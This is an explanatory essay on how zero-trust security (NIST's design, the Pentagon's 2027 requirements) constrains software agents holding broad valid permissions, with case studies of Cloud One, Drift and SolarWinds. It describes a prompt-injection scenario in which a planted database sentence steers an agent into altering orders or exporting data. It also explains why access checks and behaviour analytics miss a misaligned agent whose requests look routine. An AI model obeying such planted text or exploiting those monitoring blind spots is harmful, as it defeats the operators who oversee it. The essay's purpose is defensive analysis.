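# Zero-Trust Architecture and Software Agents That Hold Valid Broad Permissions

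## How zero trust decides who may do what

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which a user, device or program gains no trust from being inside an organisation's network. Each request for data or a service must pass a policy check that covers who is asking, from which machine and for what. The term dates from 2010. The US standards agency published a reference design in 2020, and the US Department of Defense has since adopted the approach for its own networks.

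The cases that motivated zero trust involved people, such as employees who sold data and attackers who stole passwords. Organisations now also give broad permissions to software agents, programs that carry out work with little supervision, for instance to plan military operations or manage cryptographic keys. An agent holds these permissions legitimately and may need most of them for its work. Zero trust might constrain the agent itself or only limit what an outsider could do with the agent's stolen credentials, depending on what the access check examines.

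### From the perimeter to the single request

The older model guards a perimeter. Firewalls separate the internal network from the internet, and a user who has logged in on the inside can use a wide range of resources. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010), then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, compared such a network to an M&M, with a hard shell and a soft centre. He objected that an attacker who got through the shell could reach everything behind it.

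His main case, though, is an insider, Philip Cummings, who worked in 1999 and 2000 on the help desk of a company that supplied software to three credit bureaus. The job gave him client passwords and subscription codes, and a criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left in 2000, but with a laptop he had programmed, his partners kept downloading reports until 2002, when Ford Motor Credit, a customer of the bureaus, noticed the bills. The US government put the damage at about 30,000 stolen identities and at least $2.7 million.

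This story involves two different faults. The codes kept working for two years after Cummings had any legitimate reason to use them, and a system that rechecks and withdraws access would have prevented that. While he was employed, however, he had the codes because his work required them. In Kindervag's other example, the access was not left over from an earlier job. Cynthia Whitehead, a branch manager at the staffing company Randstad, put more than a dozen former employees back on the payroll and collected their wages, about $300,000 over three years. Her job gave her access to both the employee records and the payroll.

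Kindervag proposed three rules: secure every access regardless of location, give each user the least privilege and enforce it strictly, and inspect and log all traffic, including internal traffic. Inspection is his answer to the Whiteheads, because he thinks organisations should verify that users do the right thing instead of assuming it. But he also writes that network packets cannot establish that a claimed identity is true, "let alone the intentions or incentives of the entity generating the packets". Inspection can therefore show what a subject did, but organisations have to infer why. He also expects logging to deter misuse, since people who know that security staff are watching will be less tempted, but this argument assumes that the subject is a person with a job to lose.

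The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned the idea into a general design in *Zero Trust Architecture*, by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), usually cited as SP 800-207. They trace the idea back beyond Kindervag to a Defense Department scheme called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against trusting network location. They define zero trust as a set of concepts for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the designers treat as already compromised. They wrote for civilian unclassified systems, and NIST guidelines do not bind national security systems without separate approval. The design is still the reference, and *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, by Borchert, Howell and colleagues (2025), describes 19 example builds of it, made with 24 collaborators using commercially available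 technology.

### One request, step by step

A hypothetical planning agent at a military headquarters drafts supply plans and has permission to read 12 databases and write to 2. In SP 800-207, the agent is a subject, meaning a person, device or program that asks for access. More specifically, it is a non-person entity, a subject with a digital identity but no human operating it. The agent asks to read the database of fuel stocks.

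The request arrives at a policy enforcement point, a gateway in front of the database. Nothing should be able to reach the database by another route. The gateway passes the request to the policy decision point, which consists of a policy engine and a policy administrator. The engine decides whether to grant access and logs the decision. The administrator then instructs the gateway to open or refuse the connection and generates any key or token the session needs. If access is granted, encrypted data flows between the agent and the database. The administrator cuts the connection when the work is finished, the session times out or a security alert comes in. These control messages travel separately from the data, because whoever compromises the policy administrator can give anyone access to resources.

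Rose and colleagues list five inputs to the engine's decision:

- the request itself, including the software and version that the requester runs;
- a database of subjects, with their identities, their assigned privileges and sometimes their past behaviour;
- a database of machines and their known condition, such as missing security updates;
- the requirements of the resource, for instance a second proof of identity or no connections from foreign addresses;
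- threat intelligence, meaning reports of current attacks and malicious software.

An organisation can require a request to meet all of these criteria, or it can weight them and require the combined score to exceed a threshold. Whether the engine considers history matters more here. An engine that evaluates each request on its own is faster, but Rose and colleagues warn that it can miss an attack that stays within the subject's allowed role. A contextual engine compares the request with the subject's usual activity. In their example, an employee in a personnel department normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, and opening more than 100 sets off an alert.

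They then claim that a contextual engine can also mitigate attacks that stay close to a "normal" set of requests. Their examples don't support this, because each one departs from habit in volume, hour or place. An employee who sells 25 records a day would not trigger an alert under the rule they describe.

The claim that every request is checked is also slightly idealised. The design grants access per session, and Rose and colleagues allow that the evaluation may have taken place only "sometime recently". Permission for one resource does not carry over to another, but a fast program can do a great deal within a session. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind a checkpoint to an airport's boarding area, where all screened passengers are trusted to the same degree. A checkpoint can't apply rules past its own position, so the design moves enforcement points as near to each resource as possible,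 though in some deployments one gateway still guards a whole data centre. In the planning agent's case, a gateway can allow or refuse writing to the table of supply orders, but it will not catch an unreasonable order for 40,000 litres of fuel unless somebody has written a rule about quantities.

### Least privilege, two keys and assumed breach

Much of this predates the term "zero trust". In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object and calls for caution in reusing the result of an earlier check. It is therefore stricter than a rule that accepts a check made "sometime recently".

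Least privilege is the principle that each program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it is that it limits the damage from accident or error. Because that reason doesn't depend on an intruder, least privilege is the part of zero trust that most plainly applies to the agent itself. But even when applied perfectly, it can't reduce access below what the job requires, so if supply planning requires 12 databases, the agent gets access to all 12.

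Separation of privilege, which they credit to Roger Needham, means that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, provided that different people, programs or organisations hold the keys. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the lock. Bank deposit boxes and the procedures for firing nuclear weapons work this way. If Randstad had required one person to reactivate an employee and another to release the wages, Whitehead would have needed an accomplice. Independence is harder to achieve when software holds the keys, because two copies of the same agent, reading the same misleading record, may well both approve the same bad order.

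The zero-trust literature contributes two further ideas. The first is identity-based access, in which policy starts from the privileges assigned to the particular subject, and the state of the machine or the network location only adjusts the result. Rose and colleagues want organisations to assign privileges individually, not merely because a subject fits some role. The second is assume breach, which means designing as though an attacker is already inside, to limit how far one failure can spread. This principle is useful for software agents only if designers assume that the agent itself may have failed, as well as that an outsider may have got in.

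### What a passed check proves

The decision fits into one function:

permit(subject, action, resource, context) = allow or deny

Context covers the circumstances that the engine takes into account: the machine, its condition, the location, the time of day, and recent behaviour. A subject's reach is the set of action-resource pairs for which the function returns "allow" in the context where the subject normally works. Saltzer and Schroeder used a closely related term, "domain", for the objects that a principal (their word for a subject) can currently access.

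The planning agent's reach contains 14 pairs, 12 of the form (read, database) and 2 of the form (write, database). A second invented program, a key agent, issues and revokes the digital certificates that 5,000 devices use to prove their identity to other systems. Its reach contains 10,000 pairs, two for each device.

Such counts are crude, because one write can do more harm than twelve reads and because they leave out what a subject can bring about indirectly. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X. The answer depends on whether O'Hara has access, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may change it, and so on. Similarly, if the key agent can issue a certificate for a cryptographic key of its own choosing, it can pose as the device named on the certificate and indirectly add that device's permissions to its own.

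Suppose a thief copies the planning agent's credential and tries it from a laptop in another country. The subject, action and resource are the same as before, but the context is wrong because the request comes from an unknown machine in an unusual location, perhaps at an odd hour. The function may well return "deny", though it may not if the thief has taken over the server on which the agent runs. The agent itself always has the right context, because the context describes the agent's own circumstances.

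Nowhere among the four arguments is there a place for the subject's aims. A well-behaved agent and a misaligned one, meaning an agent that pursues aims its operators did not intend, get the same answer to the same request. Bayes' rule gives the consequence:

P(misaligned | pass) = P(pass | misaligned) × P(misaligned) / P(pass)

If aligned and misaligned agents pass equally often, P(pass | misaligned) equals P(pass), so a pass doesn't change the probability that an agent is misaligned. An operator who starts with a suspicion of 1% still has a suspicion of 1% after a thousand passed checks. Although a pass gives the operator no evidence about the requester's intentions, it is good evidence of the requester's identity. Suppose one request in ten comes from a thief, thieves pass the context checks 20% of the time, and the genuine agent passes 99% of the time. After a pass, the probability of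 a thief falls from 10% to about 2.2%. These figures are made up, but a pass lowers the probability of a thief whenever thieves pass less often than the genuine agent.

The one exception is a contextual engine, which uses the subject's history as an input. If bad aims lead to unusual requests, agents with bad aims will pass less often than agents with good ones, so a pass is some evidence of good aims. This evidence is weaker when the agent's normal work is more varied. For a planner that consults 12 databases in changing combinations all day, very little may count as unusual.

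The context could also include a stated purpose. The agent would supply that statement, which may be false, so it becomes useful when somebody else examines it before access is granted. Saltzer and Schroeder call a rule requiring this kind of check a "prescript", and they value it because it gives people a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

### Thieves, steered agents and agents that fail by themselves

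Section 5.3 of SP 800-207 covers both stolen credentials and insiders. Rose and colleagues write that a properly implemented zero-trust design reduces the risk that an attacker gains broad access by either route. A compromised account should not be able to reach resources outside its normal purview, so an attacker can't use it to move laterally through the network. A second proof of identity at login may reduce losses further. They acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still reach whatever the account may reach. For example, someone with a personnel officer's credentials and work laptop can still open the employee database. They therefore expect attackers to first target the accounts with access to what they want. The section bases these claims on reasoning from the design and cites no trials or incident figures.

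For an agent with broad permissions, it helps to split the problem differently, by where the bad request originates.

Zero trust works best against a stolen credential, when someone other than the agent makes the request. The context checks may expose the thief, the operators can revoke the credential, and least privilege limits the damage to what the agent's permissions allow. Broad permissions are still a risk because they make the credential worth stealing.

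A steered agent makes the request itself, on an outsider's behalf. Suppose an outsider plants a sentence in one of the planning agent's 12 databases, worded as an instruction to change a supply order, and the agent follows it. Security specialists call this prompt injection when the agent runs on a language model. They call the agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The outsider never logs in to the order system. The credential is genuine, the server is the right one, and the agent has permission to write. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might induce a software agent to perform a task the attacker has no privilege to perform, and that agents often have to meet a lower standard of authentication than human administrators do.

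They also called the authentication of such agents an open issue, and NIST has not resolved it. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks the public how zero-trust principles can apply to agent authorisation, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), the agency is developing tests of agent hijacking, and that a request for information on agent security drew over 500 responses, which will inform a set of security controls for AI agents.

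An agent can also go wrong with no outsider involved and no false identity to expose. It may make a mistake, such as reading gallons as litres and ordering the wrong amount of fuel, or it may be misaligned. Human insiders make mistakes too. Forrester's *Developing a Framework to Improve Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013) cites the firm's own survey, in which insiders, by malice or by accident, were more likely than outside attackers to cause a breach. The closest thing in SP 800-207 to a misaligned agent is the malicious insider of section 5.3, and the concession made there applies here too. Least privilege still stops the planning agent from writing to a third database, however badly it goes wrong. Within its 14 pairs, the access check will not stop it unless its behaviour looks odd or some action needs a second key.

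The key agent is harder to limit. If a faulty rule leads it to revoke all 5,000 certificates, every device loses the identity it needs to connect, even though each request was permitted. A contextual engine might halt the run on volume alone, as with the personnel records. But after a real compromise, operators want the agent to revoke certificates in bulk, and a limit low enough to catch the mistake would also slow that response.

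## The Pentagon's zero-trust strategy and its rules for software identities

Organisations can follow NIST's reference design in part or not at all. The US Department of Defense has turned the same ideas into a list of requirements with a deadline, and some of them cover software as well as people. A military headquarters that ran the planning agent or the key agent would have to meet these requirements.

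### The threat and the timetable

The *DoD Zero Trust Strategy* is dated 21 October 2022, and the Department of Defense released it that November. It opens with adversaries who are already inside the department's networks, stealing data and "exploiting the Department's users". It lists China first, calling it the department's "pacing challenge". The department says other state-backed groups and individual attackers also often get through the perimeter and then "roam freely". A later list of threats adds criminals and malicious insiders.

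Insiders get little attention after that. The department promises to contain the damage quickly "if a device, network, user, or credential is compromised", which usually means an outsider has taken it over. An agent that goes wrong by itself doesn't fit any of these four cases well.

The department also wants zero trust to widen access. Officers who select targets need data quickly, and the department says much of that data is held in separate stores and in impractical formats. In another of its scenarios, a contractor's employee works overseas, outside normal business hours, and gets into a sensitive network soon after passing the identity checks. Allowing this makes sense for contractors, but it makes a foreign location or an odd hour a weaker sign that someone has stolen the planning agent's credential, so the check has to rely more on the machine and the credential.

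The work falls under seven pillars: users, devices, applications and workloads, data, network and environment, automation and orchestration, and visibility and analytics. Data is the central pillar, and the others have to work together to protect it. Each pillar contains capabilities, such as privileged access management, and each capability contains activities, the specific tasks a military service or agency has to do. The Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Execution Roadmap v1.1* (2024) counts 45 capabilities and 152 activities.

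Of those activities, 91 make up the "target level", which the whole department must reach by 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027. The other 61 belong to an "advanced level", which the department will require of only a limited number of systems within the strategy's timeframe. Most capabilities include activities from both levels, so a service can meet the deadline for a capability without completing the parts that matter most for a software agent.

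Services and agencies choose their own products, and the owners of older systems that can't comply may apply each year for a waiver. A software agent that works across old and new systems will face strict checks in some places and weak ones in others.

The strategy's principles explicitly cover software. Non-person entities must work under least privilege, as users do, and the department wants every application treated as untrusted until it authenticates. In a scenario about machines and other non-person entities, administrators know that everything on the network is enrolled and up to date, and that nobody has modified it without their knowledge. These checks on the software's condition could catch an agent whose code an intruder has altered, but not a misaligned agent running the approved version.

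### An identity for every program

The December 2024 edition of the Department of Defense's *DoD Zero Trust Activities* lists each target activity with the work it requires, its outcomes and its intended end state. Most of the work falls to "components", the department's word for its services, agencies and commands.

A component starts by compiling an inventory of the identities of both people and non-person entities, which it may do by hand at first. It then issues digital certificates, like those the key agent manages, to its managed devices and to other non-person entities that support certificates, such as web servers, routers and applications. It adds service accounts, the logins that programs use, to a central identity system. If a program can't join that system, the component has to mark it for retirement or justify an exception. By the end, every non-person entity should have a verified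 identity that the department can track across its networks.

Operators need an inventory to limit what an agent can reach and how it uses its access, though the inventory itself imposes neither limit. An operator can't withdraw the permissions of an agent that nobody has recorded. If three programs share one service account, the logs will show what the account did but not which program did it.

The recorded facts give little basis for judging an agent's conduct. The identity system holds "static attributes" for each non-person entity, and a separate inventory of applications lists details such as vendor, version and patch level. An agent built on a language model can start to behave differently when someone edits its instructions or adds a document to a database it reads, and these records would not necessarily change.

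Defense Department components must authenticate users and non-person entities at least once per session, and another target activity adds further authentication during the session. A later edition of the list asks both people and "non-user entities" for two of three proofs of identity: something they know, something they hold, or a bodily feature such as a fingerprint. A program can offer only the first two, such as a password and a key, and these may well be stored on the same server, where an attacker who takes over the server would get both.

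### Privileges that switch on and off

Privileged accounts, such as an administrator's, can change systems and other people's access to them. Department of Defense components have to move these accounts into a privileged access management system, which controls who may use elevated rights. They then introduce "just-in-time" access, which grants rights only while somebody needs them, and "just-enough administration", which limits those rights to what the job requires. In a related activity, components audit how users and groups use their permissions and revoke the excess.

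These rules limit what an agent can access and for how long, and they are the strongest on the list for an agent with too many permissions. An audit would reveal a thirteenth database that the planning agent had permission to read but never opened, though it would leave the agent's access to the 12 it needs.

It is less clear how much of this applies to software. The department requires just-in-time rights for "administrative users". The key agent would presumably count as one, since it decides which devices have a valid identity. The planning agent reads stock figures and writes orders, as a clerk would, but administers nothing, so it may well hold its 14 permissions around the clock.

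The audit rule mentions "application/service-based identities". That could mean the accounts that programs use, or accounts that an application keeps for its own human users instead of relying on the central system. The second meaning seems more likely, because in an activity about authentication the department tells components not to use such identities, which would be an odd instruction if it meant all software accounts. If so, the rule is less useful here.

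In the later edition, the Department of Defense defines least privilege as the minimum access needed for "routine, legitimate tasks". This definition might help with the key agent, because revoking 5,000 certificates at once is not routine. A component could let the agent revoke certificates one at a time by default and require it to request an elevated right for bulk revocation.

Whether this would stop a faulty rule depends on who answers the request. If software grants it automatically, the agent asks and carries on. The department plans activities called "Real time Approvals & JIT/JEA Analytics", which add approvals and a search for anomalies to privileged access, but they are not among the 91 target activities. The department also describes this stage as "using automation", so even then a person may not give the approval.

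### Gateways and labelled data

The target level calls NIST's policy decision and enforcement points "resource authorization gateways". Defense Department components put these gateways in front of externally accessible applications first, and then in front of every application that can work with one. They either retire the remaining applications or accept the risk. Other activities limit access for each identity and apply policy to API calls, the requests that programs send each other.

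A gateway limits what an agent can reach, and it can set that limit for individual calls. It could let the planning agent draft an order but not release it, though only if the ordering system has separate calls for the two steps.

The Department of Defense tells its components to draw on the user, data, network and device pillars when they write the access profiles behind the gateways. This guidance omits the applications pillar, so components don't have to consider what they know about an agent as software, such as its suppliers and known flaws, when it requests access.

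Components also have to control which programs may run. An approved agent is on the list of permitted programs, so this rule affects it only when it tries to start another program, such as a script it has just written. Even then, the rule may not stop the script, because it may run inside a permitted program. A companion tool reports unauthorised changes to files, but it would not report a bad order that the planning agent writes with its own permission, because that change is authorised.

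Data tagging works at a smaller scale. A tag is a label that may give a piece of data's classification or origin, and access rules can refer to it. Components agree on a standard, then tag their data with basic attributes. With suitable tags, the planning agent could read its own region's fuel stocks but not those of other regions in the same database. It would still have 12 read permissions, but each would cover much less data.

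At the target level, tags also support rules that restrict in advance what a subject may do with data it is entitled to read. Components write rules on the "accepted use" of data and install data loss prevention tools, which look for sensitive information on its way out. The department recommends starting the tools in monitor-only mode, and a later target activity switches them to blocking.

Suppose the sentence an outsider planted in a database tells the planning agent to send the table of fuel stocks to an outside address. The agent is allowed to read the table, but a blocking rule could still keep it from sending the table out. Such a rule limits what an outsider can make the agent do, but it would not stop a bad supply order, because the order goes to the system meant to receive it.

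The planning agent also produces data, so a supply plan it draws from 12 databases needs its own tag. If the plan inherits the strictest tag among its sources, some of the people who have to carry it out may not be able to read it. If the agent chooses the tag, it influences who can read the plan.

### Watching what the agent does

Behaviour analytics is the part of the list that deals with conduct over time. Components buy the tools and connect them to the identity system. They work out what activity is normal, write alerts for departures from it, and build a risk profile of each subject. The Department of Defense wants these profiles to feed into the access rules, which would give the decision point something like NIST's contextual engine. The department says the analytics are meant to deal with compromised accounts, suspicious activity and insider threats.

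This group concerns how a subject uses its access. It acts only after the behaviour has begun and, like any contextual engine, can miss harmful behaviour that looks routine.

The strategy calls for less behavioural monitoring of software than of people. The descriptions refer to "subjects", a word broad enough to include agents, and the tools are called "user and entity behaviour analytics", but the activities themselves set baselines for users and devices. The Department of Defense lists "Entity Activity Monitoring" under device authorisation as a way to identify anomalous activity, but it is not among the 91 activities due by 2027. A component may therefore be able to meet the deadline with detailed profiles of its staff and laptops but very little information on how its software agents behave.

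### Progress by late 2026

By February 2025, 28 months after the strategy was dated, the department had completed 14% of the target activities across its 58 components, according to the Department of Defense's *'Zero Trust' Architecture Could Prevent Adversary Data Theft, Protect Warfighters* (2025). Colonel Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the office that runs the programme, said it was doing well but was not "anywhere close to being done".

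That works out at half a percentage point a month. To finish the other 86% in the remaining 31 months, the department needed about 2.8 points a month. Much work remained, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because a large programme buys and installs first and may complete many activities near the end. The figure is also now old.

Kipe singled out a shared identity system and data tagging as work that had to move faster. Both matter for software agents, because one component can't reliably recognise another's agent without a shared identity system, and the finer rules about data can't be applied until the data is tagged.

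The identity system was still a problem in November 2026, when the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which is responsible for identity services across the department, asked companies for a prototype of a new one (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). DISA is supposed to have a service that works up to the secret level by September 2027, the same month as the target-level deadline. It called the system the "critical first layer" of the department's zero-trust architecture.

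DISA acknowledged that the present system's directories are fragmented and that the tool that lets users work across the boundaries between services causes severe delays. It also said that the system's older authorisation models prevent "dynamic evaluation" of a subject's attributes. A component that relies on those models to control access will struggle to switch privileges on and off as circumstances change, as the rules on privileged access require.

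Some of the system's workflows also break financial reporting rules because they don't separate roles properly. Cynthia Whitehead's payroll fraud at Randstad depended on this kind of weakness. An agent with two roles that should belong to different subjects could do similar damage, with or without malicious intent. DISA hasn't published its detailed requirements, so outsiders can't tell how it wants the prototype to treat software agents.

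Fragmentation goes beyond DISA. In December 2026 Ryan McArthur, an official in the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that the Pentagon and the military departments run multiple identity systems and multiple systems for privileged access. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation* also quotes him as saying of the department's records, "I can't make decisions on three-month-old Excel sheets." An agent that works for several services could have an identity in each of their systems, and anyone who had to shut it down quickly would need to find them all.

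Some parts of the department are further along. In February 2026 Gary Buchanan, the chief information security officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said his agency was in the second year of its implementation and on schedule. The agency had first paid for identity, access management and auditing, then offered them to its programmes as common services. According to MeriTalk's *Military Cyber Leaders Accelerate Zero Trust, Modernization Efforts*, the department planned to update the strategy during 2026.

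### Weapons and industrial equipment

The 2027 deadline applies to ordinary information networks. Operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, power supplies and ship systems, follows a slower timetable. The department issued separate zero-trust guidance for operational technology in 2025, and MeriTalk reports that the department planned further guidance for weapon systems and critical defence infrastructure.

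The department now aims to begin introducing the tools in operational technology and weapons by 2030, according to UA.News' *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons*, a summary of reporting by Defense News. Complete protection would come later. Comments by Patrick Thompson of the US Coast Guard suggest why the work takes so long. He said that certifying a gun system takes 15 years and that some hardware changes require opening the ship's hull.

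In the meantime, the department has set more modest requirements. A guide from early 2026 calls for continuous availability of equipment, updates where possible, and basic protection. Operators had 30 days to submit plans for closing their security gaps and up to a year to make existing systems comply. In April, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon added 26 measures for older systems.

This could leave the last step of the planning agent's work the least protected. The agent may face a careful check when it writes an order to a database. But if the order then passes to a fuel depot whose equipment accepts any well-formed instruction, nothing there checks who sent it or whether the quantity makes sense.

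### The breach of Cloud One

In late November 2026, news broke of an intrusion into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. Cloud One runs applications for pay, personnel and logistics. It also hosts a system that combines air defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites. In a 2023 commentary, Cloud One's managers had claimed a "100% success rate" against attempts to break in.

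Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* relies on five unnamed sources, three of whom described the breach. Two of them said it was discovered during work to upgrade the system, within about a month before the article was published. Reuters could not establish who the intruders were, how far they got or whether they took any data.

The Pentagon has not officially confirmed the attack. McArthur declined to discuss the details and said the information came from a leak, according to UA.News' *Reported breach of Cloud One draws attention to zero trust*. A person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press that classified and mission-essential systems were not affected, according to STL.News' *Air Force Cloud Breach Raises U.S. Security Concerns* (2026).

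The only public account of the cause comes from one source, who told Reuters that the intruders used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane. The control plane is the part of a cloud platform from which administrators create, configure and shut down everything else, and the source compared it to a universal remote. Nobody has publicly identified the vulnerability.

UA.News reports that Cloud One uses a zero-trust architecture, but there is no public account of which of the 91 activities it had completed, so it would be rash to treat the breach as a test of the whole approach. If the source is right about how the intruders got in, the incident shows a familiar weakness. A flaw in the software can let an intruder act without satisfying the access policy, and every application on the platform relies on the control plane as a trusted component. Rose and colleagues gave a similar warning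 about the policy administrator in NIST's design. If the Associated Press's source is right about the damage, the barriers between systems may have held, or the intruders may not have tried to cross them.

An agent that manages a cloud platform would be given access to the control plane, so it would not need to exploit a vulnerability. An error by the agent could spread to as many applications as the intruders could have reached.

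John Kindervag, who now works as a zero-trust architect, responded to the reports by saying that zero trust is a strategy, not a list of requirements that an organisation completes once. The department's way of counting progress encourages components to treat zero trust as such a list, because many of the 91 end states amount to having a tool in place. A component can install a data loss prevention tool with poor rules and still count the activity as complete.

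The response to the breach also caused problems. Some users lost their administrator rights, according to Reuters, and the platform stopped accepting updates to the applications already running on it. Withdrawing permissions on that scale left Air Force staff unable to install fixes just as a new batch of serious software vulnerabilities became public, though it may well have been the right decision.

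## Outsiders who act through trusted software

If Reuters' source is right about Cloud One, the intruders needed no permissions of their own, because the control plane already had all the permissions they could use. Outsiders also used the authority of trusted programs in the 2025 data thefts through the AI chat agent Drift and the 2020 compromise of the monitoring software SolarWinds Orion, both of which are much better documented. An older and much smaller accident, in which a compiler overwrote a company's billing records, shows that a program can misuse its authority even when nobody has stolen a credential or altered its code.

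### The Drift thefts

Drift belongs to the software company Salesloft, and its users are mostly sales teams. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, an online service that holds their customer records. When an administrator approves the connection, Salesforce issues an OAuth token, a string of characters that Drift sends with its requests instead of a password. Drift's systems therefore held working tokens for hundreds of organisations.

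According to Salesloft, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the thieves began with the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. Between March and June 2025 they downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the systems of Salesloft and Drift. They then entered Drift's space on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and took the tokens. Salesloft's version contradicts Larry Kovalsky of the security vendor Netskope, who has written that nobody had to breach Drift itself. The difference matters because intruders inside Drift's own systems might have done more than copy tokens.

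Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves then used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. They first counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported the records in bulk. Google thinks they mainly wanted credentials, since they searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

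Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. This figure must include some that lost nothing, though other accounts often repeat it as a count of victims. For instance, the thieves targeted the identity company Okta but failed to get in. By the time CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that the campaign affected them.

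Nobody has suggested that Drift's language model was at fault. The thieves would have got the same records from a program with no AI.

### How much a stolen token is worth

The number of records that thieves can take with stolen tokens is roughly

N × v × a × r

where N is the number of tokens stolen, v is the share that are still valid when the thieves use them, a is the share of those that the service accepts from the thieves' machines, and r is the average number of records that an accepted token opens. Because the factors multiply, a customer that gets any of the last three down to zero for its own token loses nothing.

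Okta had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from a list of network addresses, and Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits that restriction with blocking the thieves. Google's list of the addresses the thieves used makes this plausible. Of the 20 addresses, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the other two belonged to commercial cloud providers, so almost any check on location would have flagged these requests as unusual.

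Few customers had such a restriction in place. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that companies have to set them up by hand, with help from each supplier, and that this can take days or weeks of testing. Okta also recommends binding a token to the program that requested it. The program holds a secret key and proves with each request that it has the key, so a copied token is useless on another machine. Okta sells products that do this, so its advice calls for some caution, but the method addresses what went wrong here.

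Both measures, though, depend on the thief working from somewhere else. The Drift thieves had been inside Drift's own cloud environment. If they had sent their queries from Drift's servers, the address would have been right, and they could probably have used the secret key too if it was stored there.

The security company Zscaler stopped using Drift in July, for unrelated reasons, but left the token active and planned to retire it at the end of August. The thieves used it to take customers' names, phone numbers and licensing details, and the text of some support cases. This is the same fault as in the Cummings case, except that the unneeded access stayed active for weeks instead of two years. If Zscaler had withdrawn the token when it stopped using Drift, the thieves would have got nothing from it.

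A short lifetime would have helped less for a customer that was still using Drift, because the thieves also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain a new access token when the old one expires. Even without renewal, an access token that lasts an hour may give a thief enough time. One of the queries that Google published was for up to 10,000 support cases at once, and Bradbury suspects that a single script did the whole job. Short lifetimes work well only if the thief can't renew the token, for example because the service binds the refresh token to Drift's servers too, or because someone has to approve each new access token.

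The last factor, r, depends on how narrow the token's permissions are. Google has not published what Drift's tokens allowed. Kovalsky describes their access as broad and rarely reviewed. A sales chat agent may well need contact details, but for most customers it probably doesn't need to read support cases, where people sometimes paste passwords. In a smaller theft on 9 August, the thieves used Drift's email tokens to read a few Google Workspace mailboxes. They could open only the mailboxes that customers had specifically connected to Drift.

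Even a narrow token can expose systems beyond its own scope, because anyone who reads a support case containing an AWS key can reach whatever that key opens. This is the O'Hara question again, and it makes r hard to estimate in advance. Kovalsky reports that in May 2026 CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian federal networks, joined the National Security Agency and allied agencies in advising organisations to find out exactly what an AI agent can reach before giving it access.

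After the thefts, the FBI coordinated with CISA to issue *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances* (2025), which covers all of these factors. It recommends least privilege, restrictions by network address, monitoring of requests between programs, and regular replacement of tokens. It also describes a second group, whose members phone employees, pose as IT support and persuade them to approve a malicious program. Salesforce then issues a genuine token to the thieves' software. Binding that token to its owner doesn't help, because the thieves own it. Restricting who may approve new programs, and what those programs may read, would still help.

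After Drift, thieves took tokens from another Salesforce supplier, Gainsight, in October 2025. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) mentions access to tokens belonging to more than 200 organisations. Okta was a customer of Gainsight as well as Drift, and reports that the same controls protected it.

### A signed update from SolarWinds

The SolarWinds attackers got their own code to run inside the trusted program, Orion, whereas the Drift thieves had to steal tokens and use them from outside. Organisations use Orion to monitor and manage their networks, which requires access to many systems, so administrators commonly gave it "pervasive privileges", according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020).

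The attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, inserted a malicious file into SolarWinds' production process. SolarWinds then signed the file with its genuine certificate, and customers installed it as part of an ordinary update. The signature was valid, but a signature is evidence only of who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, not of what the code does. The Department of Defense's checks that software is approved and unmodified would have had the same limitation.

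Once installed, the malicious code contacted an internet address specific to the victim, using traffic that imitated Orion's own. If the attackers were interested in the victim, their reply sent the code to further addresses, from which they could control it directly.

SolarWinds estimates that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised update, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The attackers followed up at fewer than 100 of them, according to SolarWinds. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* gives that figure and a count of nine federal agencies. CyberScoop reported at least nine agencies and about 100 private companies for the whole campaign, in which the attackers also used other software. So the attackers followed up at fewer than 1 in 100 of the customers who received the update, mostly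 because they chose their targets.

Firewalls protected some customers from the attack. In February 2021 Senator Ron Wyden asked CISA whether firewalls in front of the Orion servers could have stopped it. CISA (2021) agreed in June that blocking all outgoing connections to the internet "would have neutralized the malware". It had also seen victims with this configuration whose firewalls stopped the connection attempts and who suffered no further exploitation. These cases are better evidence than the reasoning from design that supports most claims for zero trust.

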